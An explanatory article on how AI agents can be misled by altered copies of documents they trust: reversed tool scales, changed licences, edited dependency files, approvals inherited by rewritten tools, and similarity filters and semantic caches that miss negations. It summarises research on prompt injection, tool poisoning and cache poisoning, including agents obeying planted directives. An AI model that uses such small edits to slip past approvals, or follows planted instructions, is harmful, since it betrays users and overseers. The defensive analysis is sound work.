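# Exploiting AI agents' trust in documents that look like ones they accepted before

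## What does it mean to exploit an agent's trust in familiar documents?

An AI agent is a language model that takes actions through software tools, such as installing packages, sending requests to online services or reviewing contracts. Much of what it reads is standard text that people reuse with little change, such as a licence, a form contract or a tool description. Someone exploits an agent's trust in familiar documents when they benefit from a change to such a text that leaves it looking as it usually does, so that the agent proceeds as it would have with the original.

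A harmless case shows how small the change can be. Todoist, a to-do list application, gives every task a priority from 1 to 4. Its developer reference describes two ways to add a task through the API, the interface other programs use to reach the service. For one of them, 4 means "very urgent" and 1 is the ordinary level, while for the other, 1 is the highest. The reference also notes that the API returns 4 for the priority users see as p1 in the app. Either the two methods count in opposite directions or one of the descriptions is wrong, and a reader cannot tell which from the reference alone.

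Connectors that outside programmers have built to let agents use Todoist also disagree about priority numbers. Glama, a public directory of such software, has a copy of one connector's source file, *priority-mapper.ts*, in which 1 is the user's highest priority and the code subtracts the user's number from 5 before passing it to Todoist. Glama's listing for another connector gives the reverse scale, from 1 for low to 4 for urgent, with the comment that this maps "better to how people think about priorities". In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present these four cases as an example of one field with opposite meanings in software that people use today.

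Nobody gains from this inconsistency, and probably nobody intended it. But an agent that moves from the first connector to the second and keeps sending 1 for its most urgent tasks will file them as the least urgent. Since 1 is valid on both scales, the agent may not get an error.

A document's surface form is its wording, layout, name and format. Its substance is what it commits the reader to, permits or causes. The two connectors share a surface form (a whole number from 1 to 4, labelled "priority") but differ in substance. Documents can also look different and mean the same thing, as p1 in the app and 4 in the API do. An agent judges by familiarity when it accepts a document because it resembles a known one, without checking the content. This habit is hard to argue against because it usually works.

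Both connectors are servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 to link AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A server supplies the agent with tool definitions. According to *Tools* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the current specification for this part of the standard, a definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a machine-readable account of the inputs the tool expects. The model can then choose and call tools by itself. A schema can enforce that a priority is a whole number between 1 and 4, but the designer has to explain in prose which end of the scale is urgent, or else replace the numbers with words.

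A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and decides when to ask a person for permission. Harnesses differ a good deal in when they ask. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) compared four harnesses for programming agents. Claude Code shows the user each command and waits for approval, whereas Copilot CLI and Codex CLI run commands immediately if the user has started them in an automatic mode. Programming agents also work from dependency files, which list the outside packages a project needs. A line in such a file is little more than a package name and perhaps a version number, and a missing hyphen can be enough to bring in a stranger's code. Typosquatting, which means registering names that people easily mistake for well-known ones, relies on such errors.

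### Familiar to whom?

"The agent accepted this before" can describe quite different situations, depending on where the earlier acceptance left its trace.

The familiarity may come from the model's training. The agent has never handled this particular document, but the model was trained on thousands like it and fills in what such documents usually contain. There is little direct evidence of this in agents, but a control group in the laboratory test by Xu and colleagues provides some indirect evidence. These agents had no earlier experience with the service, and the documentation gave the range of a number without its meaning. They succeeded in every run where January was month 1, and in 40% of runs where January was month 0. With event lengths, they always succeeded when the unit was minutes, and 17% of the time when it was seconds. So the agents mostly followed a default. The experiment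 does not show where the default came from, but training on ordinary calendars and code is the obvious candidate.

A habit of this kind has no specific date or source, so there is no earlier version on file to compare the new document with. The check has to use outside evidence, either a trusted copy of the standard text or the actual results of the action. Reading more carefully helps only if the text contains the answer, and in that control group it did not.

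A tool can also be familiar because the agent called an earlier version of it and a record of that call survives in its conversation history, a memory file or a saved script. The typical error is then narrower, since the agent repeats its own old call. Xu and colleagues observed this even when the tool definition given to the agent already showed the change. The check is whether the old call still fits the current definition and whether the stored result matches the request. An agent without such a record cannot make this mistake, though it can still fall back on habits from its training.

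Trust can also take the form of a stored approval, which the harness keeps after a person clicks "always allow" or a program passes a document as safe. How well the model reads then hardly matters. If the harness filed the approval under the tool's name, a rewritten tool with the same name can inherit it, and the user isn't asked again. The MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time. Servers that have declared that they announce changes should notify the clients that subscribed to such notices, but the notice identifies neither the tool nor the difference, so the client has to fetch the list again. The Todoist connector on which 4 means urgent declares that it sends no such notices. Names are also unreliable identifiers for approvals, since the specification warns that two servers may each offer a tool called "search" and that the servers' own names may not be unique.

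A system that relies on a stored approval needs to compare what it receives with the exact thing that somebody approved. The usual tool is a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, which in practice changes whenever the file changes. Pinning means recording the approved version or its hash and refusing anything else.

Each of these checks leaves gaps, so none can replace the others. Pinning a tool definition catches any edit to its text. But in four of the changes that Xu and colleagues built, the service began interpreting a number differently while the tool definition stayed the same, so its hash would not have changed. Wiping an agent's memory removes its outdated calls but leaves any approval in the harness's settings in place. Comparing a licence with a trusted copy shows whether the wording is standard, but not whether this user ever agreed to it.

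### Prompt injection and false senders

Most public discussion of attacks on agents concerns prompt injection, which OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) defines as instructions placed in outside content to make the model do something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* likens it to phishing. Prompt injection works because a language model takes in the user's request and a retrieved web page as one body of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), stresses that the technology has no built-in division between instructions and data. It proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system that an outsider can steer into using its authority on the outsider's behalf.

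An altered standard document can be harmful without containing a hidden instruction. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) compares two hypothetical airline-ticket sellers, both charging £100. One injects an instruction to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. A filter that searches for hidden commands can catch the instruction but not the promise, which is only information and does harm only if it is false. Such a filter would also find no command in a tool description whose priority scale has been reversed, or in a contract with an altered notice period.

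Schlichtkrull also measured how readily models pass such information on. In 60 invented cases, a research agent had found a misleading document and had to decide whether to include it in a summary for the user. The 19 models, all from 2025 or earlier, included it in between 62% and 98% of cases. When the agent also received a fact-check of the claim and a warning about the source, the range fell to between 0% and 32%. None of the 60 documents was an altered copy of something the agent had reason to recognise. Familiarity might make a model less careful, or it might make an altered detail easier to notice. The remedy carries over to familiar documents, however. The improvement came from evidence outside the document, and Schlichtkrull argues that such evidence is necessary because true and false claims generally look alike in the text.

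Some familiar documents consist of instructions. The plainest example is a dependency file, which lists things to install. Exploiting trust in such a document differs from prompt injection in who authorised the agent to follow the instructions. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) separates two cases. In one, an agent mistakes a stranger's instruction for the user's. In the other, the user knowingly gives authority to a document, for example by asking the agent to follow a recipe, and the recipe's steps then count as authorised within that scope. Similarly, a user who asks an agent to set up a project has given authority to the project's dependency file. If somebody has altered that file, the agent is still right about whom it is acting for, but it is following the wrong list.

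Impersonating a sender exploits a different belief, the agent's belief about who is speaking. *ClawSafety* (2026), a set of laboratory attacks on agents, found that planted emails worked best when they seemed to come from a colleague in day-to-day operations, rather than from a superior, junior staff or an automated system. It attributes this to the agents responding more to how plausible the request was for someone in that role than to the sender's rank. A familiar document can mislead an agent without any impersonation. For example, the genuine maintainer of a genuine tool can publish a new version with a different meaning, and it will pass every check on the sender's identity.

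A rough way to sort cases is to ask whether the deception would still work if the text contained no instructions the user hadn't authorised and really came from its apparent source. If it would, the deception relies on the document's familiarity.

Many real attacks will fail that test and still belong partly to the subject, because attackers have no reason to keep to one category. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* notes that the most effective attacks in practice increasingly resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through ordinary-seeming requests. *ClawSafety* describes a case in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 took a familiar file name as a sign of trustworthiness, and compares this to software supply-chain attacks. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents on legal work with prompt injections planted among case notes and stored documents, and the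 models treated the planted directives like genuine ones. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted most such attacks when the content was openly harmful, but far fewer when it read like a normal step in the workflow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists injected instructions, injected false data and "tool poisoning" (malicious instructions in a tool's name or description) as separate routes of attack. If a tool definition was clean when the user approved it and later acquired a malicious instruction, that would be tool poisoning that also exploits a stored approval, because the old approval lets the new instruction through.

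### Where the evidence comes from

Several fields each study part of this problem. Software security research documents real attacks, surveys public code, and offers the most developed remedies. Researchers who test language models run controlled experiments, usually on small invented services. Contract law deals with disputes over standard forms that people accepted without reading, especially contracts of adhesion, which one side drafts and the other can only accept or reject. The signers in those disputes were people, and how much of this law applies to software is itself a legal question.

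The complete pattern has four parts: an earlier acceptance, a later version with the same look but different substance, somebody who profits, and an agent that acts on the result. Published experiments tend to leave out at least one. Bagmar and Saraf took the attacker's side and measured real installations, but each agent met a project its user had only just downloaded, so the only familiarity came from the model's general knowledge of well-known packages. Xu and colleagues gave their agents a real history of successful use and then changed the tool without notice, but included no adversary. Schlichtkrull included a deceiver but no earlier version. An attacker who chose which detail to change, and when, might be more effective against experienced agents than the arbitrary changes in *Experience Rot* were, or less effective if models tend to notice the changes an attacker would find worth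 making.

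## How do programs recognise a standard document, and what can they miss?

Before an agent reads a document, other software has often compared it with known ones. Licence scanners label the files in a project, and agent frameworks include filters that discard a text as a duplicate or accept a rewritten instruction as unchanged. Each of these programs compares two texts and returns a verdict or a score, so it can miss changes that it doesn't count as differences.

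An invented hotel rule of 20 different words is enough to compare the main methods: "Guests may bring their own food and drink into the garden on any day when our hotel kitchen is closed." Suppose someone adds "not" after "may".

The strictest method is exact comparison, in which the program checks whether the new text matches a stored copy character by character. If the program has kept only a content hash, it computes the hash of the new text and compares the two. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any length into 64 characters. Adding the word "not" changes the hash completely, but so does adding a space. Pinning relies on detecting a changed hash, so it can't show whether an edit matters. A program can tolerate trivial differences by normalising both texts first, for instance by converting them to lower case.

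Edit distance instead counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one text into the other. A program finds it by filling in a table, where d(i, j) is the distance between the first i words of one text and the first j words of the other. If either i or j is 0, the distance is the number of words in the other text's portion. Every other entry is the smallest of d(i−1, j) + 1, d(i, j−1) + 1 and d(i−1, j−1) + c, where c is 0 if word i of the first text matches word j of the second and 1 if it doesn't. The last entry is the distance between the full texts. The same procedure works on characters, and the extra "not" counts as one edit in words or, with its space, four in characters.

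Word overlap treats each text as a set of words, A and B, and ignores their order. The Jaccard similarity is the number of shared words divided by the number of words that appear in either text, J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|. The Dice coefficient is D = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|). The two measures always rank pairs of texts in the same order, since D = 2J / (1 + J). The original rule has 20 words, the altered one has 21, and they share 20. The table compares this edit with two harmless ones, assuming the program ignores capitals except when it computes the hash.

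| Change to the rule | Content hash | Edit distance in words | Jaccard | Dice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "may" becomes "may not" | different | 1 | 20/21 ≈ 0.95 | 40/41 ≈ 0.98 |
| "closed" becomes "shut" | different | 1 | 19/21 ≈ 0.90 | 38/40 = 0.95 |
| the whole rule in capitals | different | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding "not" to reverse the rule gives a higher score than replacing a word with a synonym, because an insertion changes the overlap less than a swap does. The longer the document, the less a single edit changes the score. In a document with 1,000 distinct words, one new word lowers the Jaccard similarity only to 0.999. If the document already contains "not", adding another leaves the set unchanged and the score at 1. Sets also ignore word order, so "Alice pays Bob" and "Bob pays Alice" are identical. Counting repeated words or comparing short runs of words helps with these last two problems,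 but a small edit to a long text still produces a high score.

### Licences and their near-copies

Software licences are a good example because projects copy the same few texts over and over, with small edits that usually don't matter. SPDX, a standard for recording what software contains and on what terms, gives each licence on its list a short identifier, such as "MIT". Under its matching guidelines, a program checking whether a text counts as a given licence should ignore capitals, spacing, the licence's title, the copyright notice, the style of quotation marks and dashes, and any bullets or numbers in front of clauses. Some marked passages may vary, such as the copyright holder's name, and others may be missing. The rest must match word for word, apart from listed spelling variants. Punctuation counts because it can change the meaning of a sentence, and a text with an additional clause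 does not match. Fedora's *SPDX License Expressions* points out that one identifier can therefore cover several texts, but people have decided in advance which differences don't matter.

A similarity score doesn't show whether the differences between two documents matter. Licensee, an open-source detector that GitHub uses to label projects, first looks for an exact match after removing spacing and the copyright notice. Otherwise, it measures similarity with the Dice coefficient and returns the first licence that scores above a threshold. Its documentation gives the example of a file that is 95% similar to the MIT licence, with the other 5% "likely representing legally insignificant changes". That is a reasonable guess for ordinary files, where the differences mostly come from careless copying, but not for files that somebody has altered deliberately.

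The JSON License shows that a 5% difference in wording can change whether a licence is accepted. It is the MIT licence, about 160 words long, plus one sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Because of that sentence, the Free Software Foundation classes the licence as non-free, and the Apache Software Foundation does not let its projects include code released under it. The sentence was not hidden, and SPDX lists the JSON License under its own identifier, so a scanner that compares a file with every licence on the list can find the better match. A private edit to the MIT licence has no entry on the list, so the closest match may be the original.

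Detectors also differ in whether they measure a match against the known licence text or against the whole file. ScanCode's *FAQs* describe a collection of about 2,100 full licence texts and 32,000 shorter notices and variants. ScanCode scores each match by multiplying the share of the known text that the file contains by that text's relevance as evidence. In an example from the FAQs, four words about the GPL, a widely used licence, score 100 although the file also contains unrelated sentences. Extra words in a file need not lower the score, though ScanCode can highlight unmatched words that fall between matched ones. Google's *licensecheck* reports the percentage of the file that known licences account for, so an unfamiliar clause lowers the result. SPDX's online tool *Check license* distinguishes a "close match" from a perfect or standard one, but the user still has to find out what differs.

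AI developers have recently begun to write their own variants of the MIT licence. Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a "modified MIT" licence, which requires anyone whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or brings in more than $20 million a month, to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. Mistral's licence for Devstral 2, a programming model from December 2025, is also known as "modified MIT", but it gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. Most of the wording in both licences is the same as in the standard MIT licence, but an agent that treated them as identical to it would wrongly conclude that the Devstral 2 licence lets a company above that limit use the model.

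Reading only a licence's label is riskier still. On Licensee's *what we look at* page, the developers say the program reads the licence file by default because most popular licences must be distributed with the software, and writing "MIT" in a configuration file doesn't meet that requirement. Older reference collections may also suit AI models less well than ordinary software. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) found that the mix of licences on Hugging Face, a site where developers publish models and datasets, differs significantly from the mix on GitHub. Models from companies more often carry licences written for AI, such as Meta's for Llama 2 and Llama 3.

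### Embeddings and the word "not"

Word overlap fails in the other direction too, since two texts can mean the same and share hardly any words. Embeddings are meant to solve this. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred, and its developers train it so that texts with related content get similar lists. A program then treats two lists a and b as arrows and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

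cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of the arrow a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A cosine of 1 means the arrows point the same way, and a cosine of 0 means they are at right angles. The program accepts the pair if the cosine exceeds a threshold.

How far a "not" turns the arrow depends on the model, so nobody can work out the hotel example by hand. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives a comparable case with a long sentence about funding for grants. The cosine between the original and the edited sentence was 0.96 when "may" became "may very well" and 0.98 when the sentence was negated, so the negation turned the arrow less.

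A single example can exaggerate how often embedding models miss negation. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, opens with a sentence that eight of nine models placed closer to its negation than to a paraphrase, while the ninth placed it equally close to both. Results were more mixed on a larger collection of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Cao used software to negate the first sentence of each pair. For pairs rated at least 0.8 out of 1, the models placed the first sentence closer to its partner than to its negation in 77.25% of cases. For pairs rated between 0.6 and 0.8, they placed it closer to its negation slightly more than half the time.

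*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) reports a far more lopsided result for longer texts. For each of 8,327 short passages, a language model wrote a faithful rewrite and a near-copy with one wrong fact, such as beryllium in place of magnesium. A small embedding model placed the near-copy closer to the original than the faithful rewrite in 99.58% of cases. Length explains part of this, because the rewrites were on average about five times as long as the originals. But even among the least expanded rewrites, the near-copies were still closer on average.

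People tend to reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, while a faithful restatement can replace nearly all of its words. In the sentences used in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), natural reversals had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements about 0.06. A test that compares these two groups can't show whether a model responds to wording or to meaning. Frias therefore built a small set of pairs in which both agreements and reversals came in close and distant wording, and ran nine embedding set-ups on it. Frias measured AUROC, here the probability that a random agreeing pair scores higher than a random opposing one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing. With the natural mix of closely worded reversals and distantly worded restatements, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 comparisons. With wording held equal, the same set-ups ranged from 0.44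 to 0.815, and the two strongest reached 0.79 to 0.90 at telling a full reversal from a paraphrase.

Some embeddings can represent negation, but the filters discussed here make poor use of this because they apply one fixed cut-off to everything. In Frias's test, the best cut-off moved by between 0.11 and 0.56 depending on whether the two texts shared many words.

Frias also audited a deployed filter meant to detect when a rewritten instruction had changed its meaning. It let through all 56 altered instructions and all 15 faithful rewrites, because its threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.60 and nothing in the test scored below 0.83. A rewrite that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" scored 0.9608. The score was worse at separating weakened obligations ("must" to "should") and altered quantities from faithful rewrites than it was at separating negations. This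 was a laboratory test of a single system, with few examples, one person's labels and no attacker. Still, such a filter would be little use against an attacker, who would have good reason to keep the edit small.

The obvious fixes have had limited success. Frias added word overlap to the decision rule. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and on altered texts, was 75% on the data used to set up the rule but 53% on separately written texts, where guessing would score about 50%. Adeola retrained the small model on examples of faithful rewrites and altered near-copies. The model then ranked the faithful rewrite higher in 29.37% of cases, up from 0.42%, but its embeddings became less useful for telling whether one sentence follows from another. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, also retrained embedding models,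 using negated and hedged sentences from a language model. Cao left the models unchanged and gave more weight to the numbers in each embedding that best reflect negation. Cao would apply those weights only to tasks where negation matters, since retraining for it may hurt searches by topic.

Search engines also have to tell apart documents that differ by a negation. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) confirmed an earlier finding that most search models do no better at this than random ordering. Language models that read the candidate documents together did better than the other types, but still worse than people.

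### When a program reuses an old answer

To save money, a service can store its language model's answers in a semantic cache. When a new question scores as similar enough to an old one, the service returns the stored answer without calling the model. Xin and Abouelseoud (2026) note in *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* that "how do I pause my subscription" and "how do I cancel my subscription" score as highly similar, but they need different answers.

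Xin and Abouelseoud replayed about 210,000 requests from two public collections. On conversational questions, a threshold of 0.80 let the cache answer 99.7% of requests, but 11.4% of all requests got a wrong answer. On short search queries, the cache answered 85.6%, and 34.3% of all requests got a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the errors to 2.68% and 1.37%, but the cache answered only 36.1% and 10.9% of requests. Cheema and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off in *TweakLLM*, using questions from the website Quora. About 10% of reused answers were wrong at a threshold of 0.70. One stricter set-up cut this to 3%, but found only about a fifth of the answers it could have reused.

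The error rates from the replay are too high, however, because an answer counts as wrong whenever the two questions have different group labels in the collections. Xin and Abouelseoud had one person check a sample without seeing those labels, and estimate from this that between 81% and 88% of the supposed errors at similarities of 0.97 or more were usable answers. In many of these cases, the questions differed only in word order, such as whether "login" came before or after "credit card", but the benchmark labelled them as different in meaning. The labels were more reliable at similarities between 0.80 and 0.97, where the checker accepted 17 of 75 answers labelled wrong and found another 21 partly usable.

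Practitioners had suggested comparing only questions with the same verb, which would keep "pause" and "cancel" apart. Xin and Abouelseoud tried this on three collections, and it did not improve the checking of the remaining pairs on any of them. The method would not separate "convert audio to video" from "convert video to audio", which have the same verb and the same words.

After training on examples from the same kind of traffic, a second model that reads the new question together with the stored answer beat a plain similarity threshold at all 18 settings tested. Without that training, the second model helped on one of three collections and mostly tied or did worse on the other two. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on several years of customer messages to the telecoms company Comcast, where the share of stored answers that were safe to reuse had risen from 1.0% in the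 training period to 5.2% in the test period.

These errors were accidental, but an attacker can plant a harmful answer by getting a cache to store it under a question similar to one that ordinary users ask. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have demonstrated this against commercial caches. The paper distinguishes between how similar two questions are and whether the stored answer is valid. If both questions ask for the tallest mountain in the Alps, they match perfectly, but a stored answer of "the Matterhorn" is still wrong.

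Zhang and colleagues also argue that better ways of comparing embeddings can help only to a limited extent. An embedding compresses a text, and if the compression drops the detail that makes an answer invalid, no calculation on the embeddings alone can recover it. Their defence therefore uses the raw text of the stored question and answer. In laboratory tests against three kinds of attack, it blocked between 82.0% and 98.2% of poisoned entries at a false-positive rate of 5%. For the hardest kind, the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish fell from 30.0% to 0.6%.

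## Do language models read the text in front of them or the version they remember?

A filter that relies on a similarity score may miss an altered word. A language model that reads the whole document receives that word as input, but it can still respond as if the original were there. To measure how often this happens, researchers take a problem that is common online, change a detail so that the usual answer becomes wrong, and check which version the model answers. These laboratory tests involve no attacker, and the model only has to answer a question, not install or sign anything.

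### Puzzles with one detail changed

In *Recitation over Reasoning*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) built RoR-Bench, a collection of 158 pairs of short text problems in Chinese and 57 pairs based on images. The first problem in each pair is usually a classic from homework or a puzzle book, mostly at primary-school level. The second looks almost the same, but a changed condition means it has a different answer and solution method. They changed more than the numbers because models cope well with number changes alone.

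OpenAI's o1 gave the same answer, 12 hours, to two versions of a problem about how long a boat takes to return upstream. In both versions, the boat can travel at 15 km/h in still water and goes downstream for 8 hours on a 3 km/h current. If it sails downstream, it covers 18 × 8 = 144 km and returns at 12 km/h, which takes 12 hours. If it only drifts, it covers 3 × 8 = 24 km and returns in 2 hours.

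The average score on the text problems fell by 52 percentage points between the originals and the altered versions. DeepSeek-R1, which did best on the originals, dropped from 86% to 23%, and o1 had the highest altered score at only 30%. Models that scored higher on the originals also tended to score higher on the altered versions, with a correlation of about 0.72, but the altered scores ranged only from 13% to 30%, compared with 35% to 86% on the originals.

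Perhaps the models treated the altered word as a typo and answered the question the user seemed to intend, which would be sensible in a homework assistant. To test this, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no mistakes and that they should follow the literal meaning. Scores on the altered problems were still 47 points below scores on the originals. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 82% to 44%. For example, the model responded to a question about whether a coin game was fair by saying that nobody had defined "fair".

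Worked examples helped somewhat. For nine of the models, seeing the original problem and its solution first raised scores on the altered problems by 5 points on average, or by 12.5 points when combined with the instruction to read literally. Seeing five other altered problems with their solutions raised scores by 10 points. But seeing the original problem doesn't always help. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang and colleagues (2025) altered harder mathematics problems and found that models sometimes applied a learned method without checking whether it still fitted. Giving them the original problem as an example made this worse.

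The models did especially badly on the problems that had no solution after the change, with none scoring above 15%. With the literal-reading instruction and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5 rose from 13% to 58%, but DeepSeek-R1 only from 3% to 11%. GPT-4o, which marked the responses, had the correct answer to compare with, but it disputed the problem instead of marking the response unless its instructions insisted that the problem and the answer were right. A second model used to check the first could have the same trouble.

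A low score on an altered problem doesn't prove that the model was recalling the original, since the new problem may be harder. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) avoids this ambiguity by making 97 well-known puzzles easier. In one of them, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to work out whether they can all end up the same colour. They can't, and proving it takes some thought. With 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, they clearly can, because the purple and yellow ones can pair off and all turn maroon.

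All ten models in the main comparison did worse on the easy versions than on the hard ones, by 13 to 62 points. Four people also read the solutions from eight of the models, looking for assumptions or steps left over from the original puzzle. They found some in 80 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 97 solutions and 34 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. A leftover didn't always spoil the final answer, so a test that only counts correct answers would miss some of them. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 went through the argument about remainders that solves the hard one, found that it no longer ruled anything out, and answered "yes" without showing how the chameleons would get there.

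### Riddles with the trick removed

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles and wrote a version of each with the trick removed. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, and the solver has to realise that Sunday is the horse's name. In the altered version, the cowboy rides out on Monday, so there is nothing to explain. Nine models answered all 60 riddles, original and altered, ten times each. A hundred people recruited through Princeton University each answered three original and three altered riddles.

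The models got 84.9% of the genuine riddles right and 50.7% of the altered ones. People went the other way, with 50.5% and 80.5%.

The change did have some effect on the models' answers. Fascendini and colleagues also recorded how often an answer relied on inventive reasoning, meaning wordplay or some other non-literal reading. For the models, this share fell from 82.7% on genuine riddles to 49.7% on altered ones. That is still far too high, because the altered riddles no longer contain a trick. People used inventive reasoning in only 11.6% of their answers to them. About nine in ten of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick.

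Some of the altered questions are strange. Nobody would normally ask "How is this possible?" about a man who arrives on Sunday, stays one night and leaves on Monday, and a reader could reasonably suspect a catch. The scoring partly allowed for this by accepting some other logical answers, including a horse called Sunday. The human participants saw the same wording, and most of them took it literally.

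A more serious problem with the comparison is that the people and the models started with different knowledge. The researchers discarded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, whereas the models could recite many of them almost word for word. So the experiment shows that newcomers can read the altered questions correctly, but not that people who had heard the original many times would too.

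### Evidence that models follow the new text

Other tests had more favourable results. In 2022, Google changed the wording or the numbers in problems that Minerva, its language model for mathematics, had solved, and found no clear bias towards the original versions. But this evidence comes from an old model and a milder kind of change. A problem with new numbers can usually be solved by the same method, so a model can follow a familiar routine and still get it right.

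Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made similar changes to school arithmetic problems in *GSM-Symbolic* and drew a gloomier conclusion. Accuracy fell when they changed the numbers, and fell much further when they added an irrelevant remark. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, dropped from 94.9% to 63.0%. They took these drops as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, dispute that conclusion on statistical grounds. A rerun from the same year, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, focuses on the added remarks. The original remarks were never released, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones for 945 problems, and accuracy fell about as much as it had in 2024. But many of the new remarks could reasonably have affected the answer. If a problem mentions that the goods cost €12 each last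 month, it may not be clear which price to use. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the remarks to be irrelevant, and on those problems GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most 2 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

A language model decided which remarks were fair, so the filtering may have removed the ones that mislead language models. A second model didn't agree very well with the first, keeping 36% of the remarks instead of 12%, but the drop was close to zero with either selection. The criticism still seems right to me as a warning that a wrong answer on this kind of test sometimes means the question was unclear.

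*MATHEMAGIC* (O'Brien, Haddow and colleagues, 2025) changed the rules of arithmetic, for example by making the plus sign stand for multiplication. When the prompt stated the new rule, GPT-5 got 83.7% of the answers right and the smaller GPT-4o mini got 71.4%. Most models did worse when they had to work out the rule from examples. With 512 examples, GPT-4o mini fell to 47.3%, though GPT-5 rose to 87.7%.

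The models took the strange examples into account, at least in part. When given 64 examples that all followed one altered rule, Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, reverted to ordinary arithmetic in 14.5% of the cases where this would give a wrong answer. That rose to 44.5% when each example followed a different rule.

An altered standard document is somewhere between the two set-ups. The model can read the new wording, as it can in the version with a stated rule, but the wording isn't marked as new.

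### How far has the effect shrunk?

Two of the tests cover older and newer models from the same companies, which gives some idea of the trend. The gap in the table is the difference, in percentage points, between the scores on the famous and altered versions.

| Test | Model | Famous version | Altered version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles, Malek and colleagues | GPT-4o | 75.3% | 19.6% | 55.7 |
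| | o3 | 87.6% | 74.2% | 13.4 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4% | 17.5% | 61.9 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 62.9% | 30.9 |
| Riddles without the trick, Fascendini and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 43.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 42.7 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 47.3 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 10.0 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 63.1 |

On the puzzles, the gap shrank by about three quarters from OpenAI's older model to its newer one, and by half from Google's older model to its newer one. Both newer models are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. On the riddles, Google's gap shrank from 47 points to 10, while OpenAI's hardly changed. Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gap of the nine models, although it also had the best score on the genuine riddles. So a capable recent model can still be very prone to this mistake.

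Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the nine models used extended reasoning, so GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 might have done much better with it. Earlier evidence on whether it helps is mixed. In RoR-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25% on the altered problems with extended reasoning and 27% without it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) found that reasoning models can follow a user's unusual conditions but tend to return to a familiar line of reasoning. For example, they applied the two-card set-up of a complicated card-guessing problem to a simplified version.

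Results on harder mathematics also show progress, but not for every model. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from AIME 2024, an American school competition, in 14 different ways. The leading commercial models mostly withstood the changes, while the open-weight models, which anyone can download, did far worse. In *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models*, Nezhurina and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning models did clearly better than earlier ones on variations of simple problems, but the reasoning models' scores still varied widely between versions with the same structure and difficulty.

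In the best cases, the gap has fallen from 56 points to 13 on the puzzles and from 47 to 10 on the riddles. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and the gap may be smaller for them.

### Recall, format or habit?

The simplest explanation is that the original appeared so often in training that the model recalls its answer before the altered detail has any effect. Malek and colleagues tested this by rewriting 64 of their easy puzzles in a new setting with the same logic. The chameleons became football fans who switch teams when they meet. All nine models in this comparison scored 5 to 19 points higher on the rewritten versions. The new setting shouldn't have helped if the models simply couldn't do the reasoning, so resemblance to the famous text accounts for at least part of the failure.

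Memory doesn't explain all of the mistakes. Even in the new setting, the models got only 48% to 80% of these supposedly obvious problems right. Some of the remaining mistakes may come from an expectation that anything in the form of a logic puzzle must be difficult. Others may be ordinary errors, and the experiment can't separate the two.

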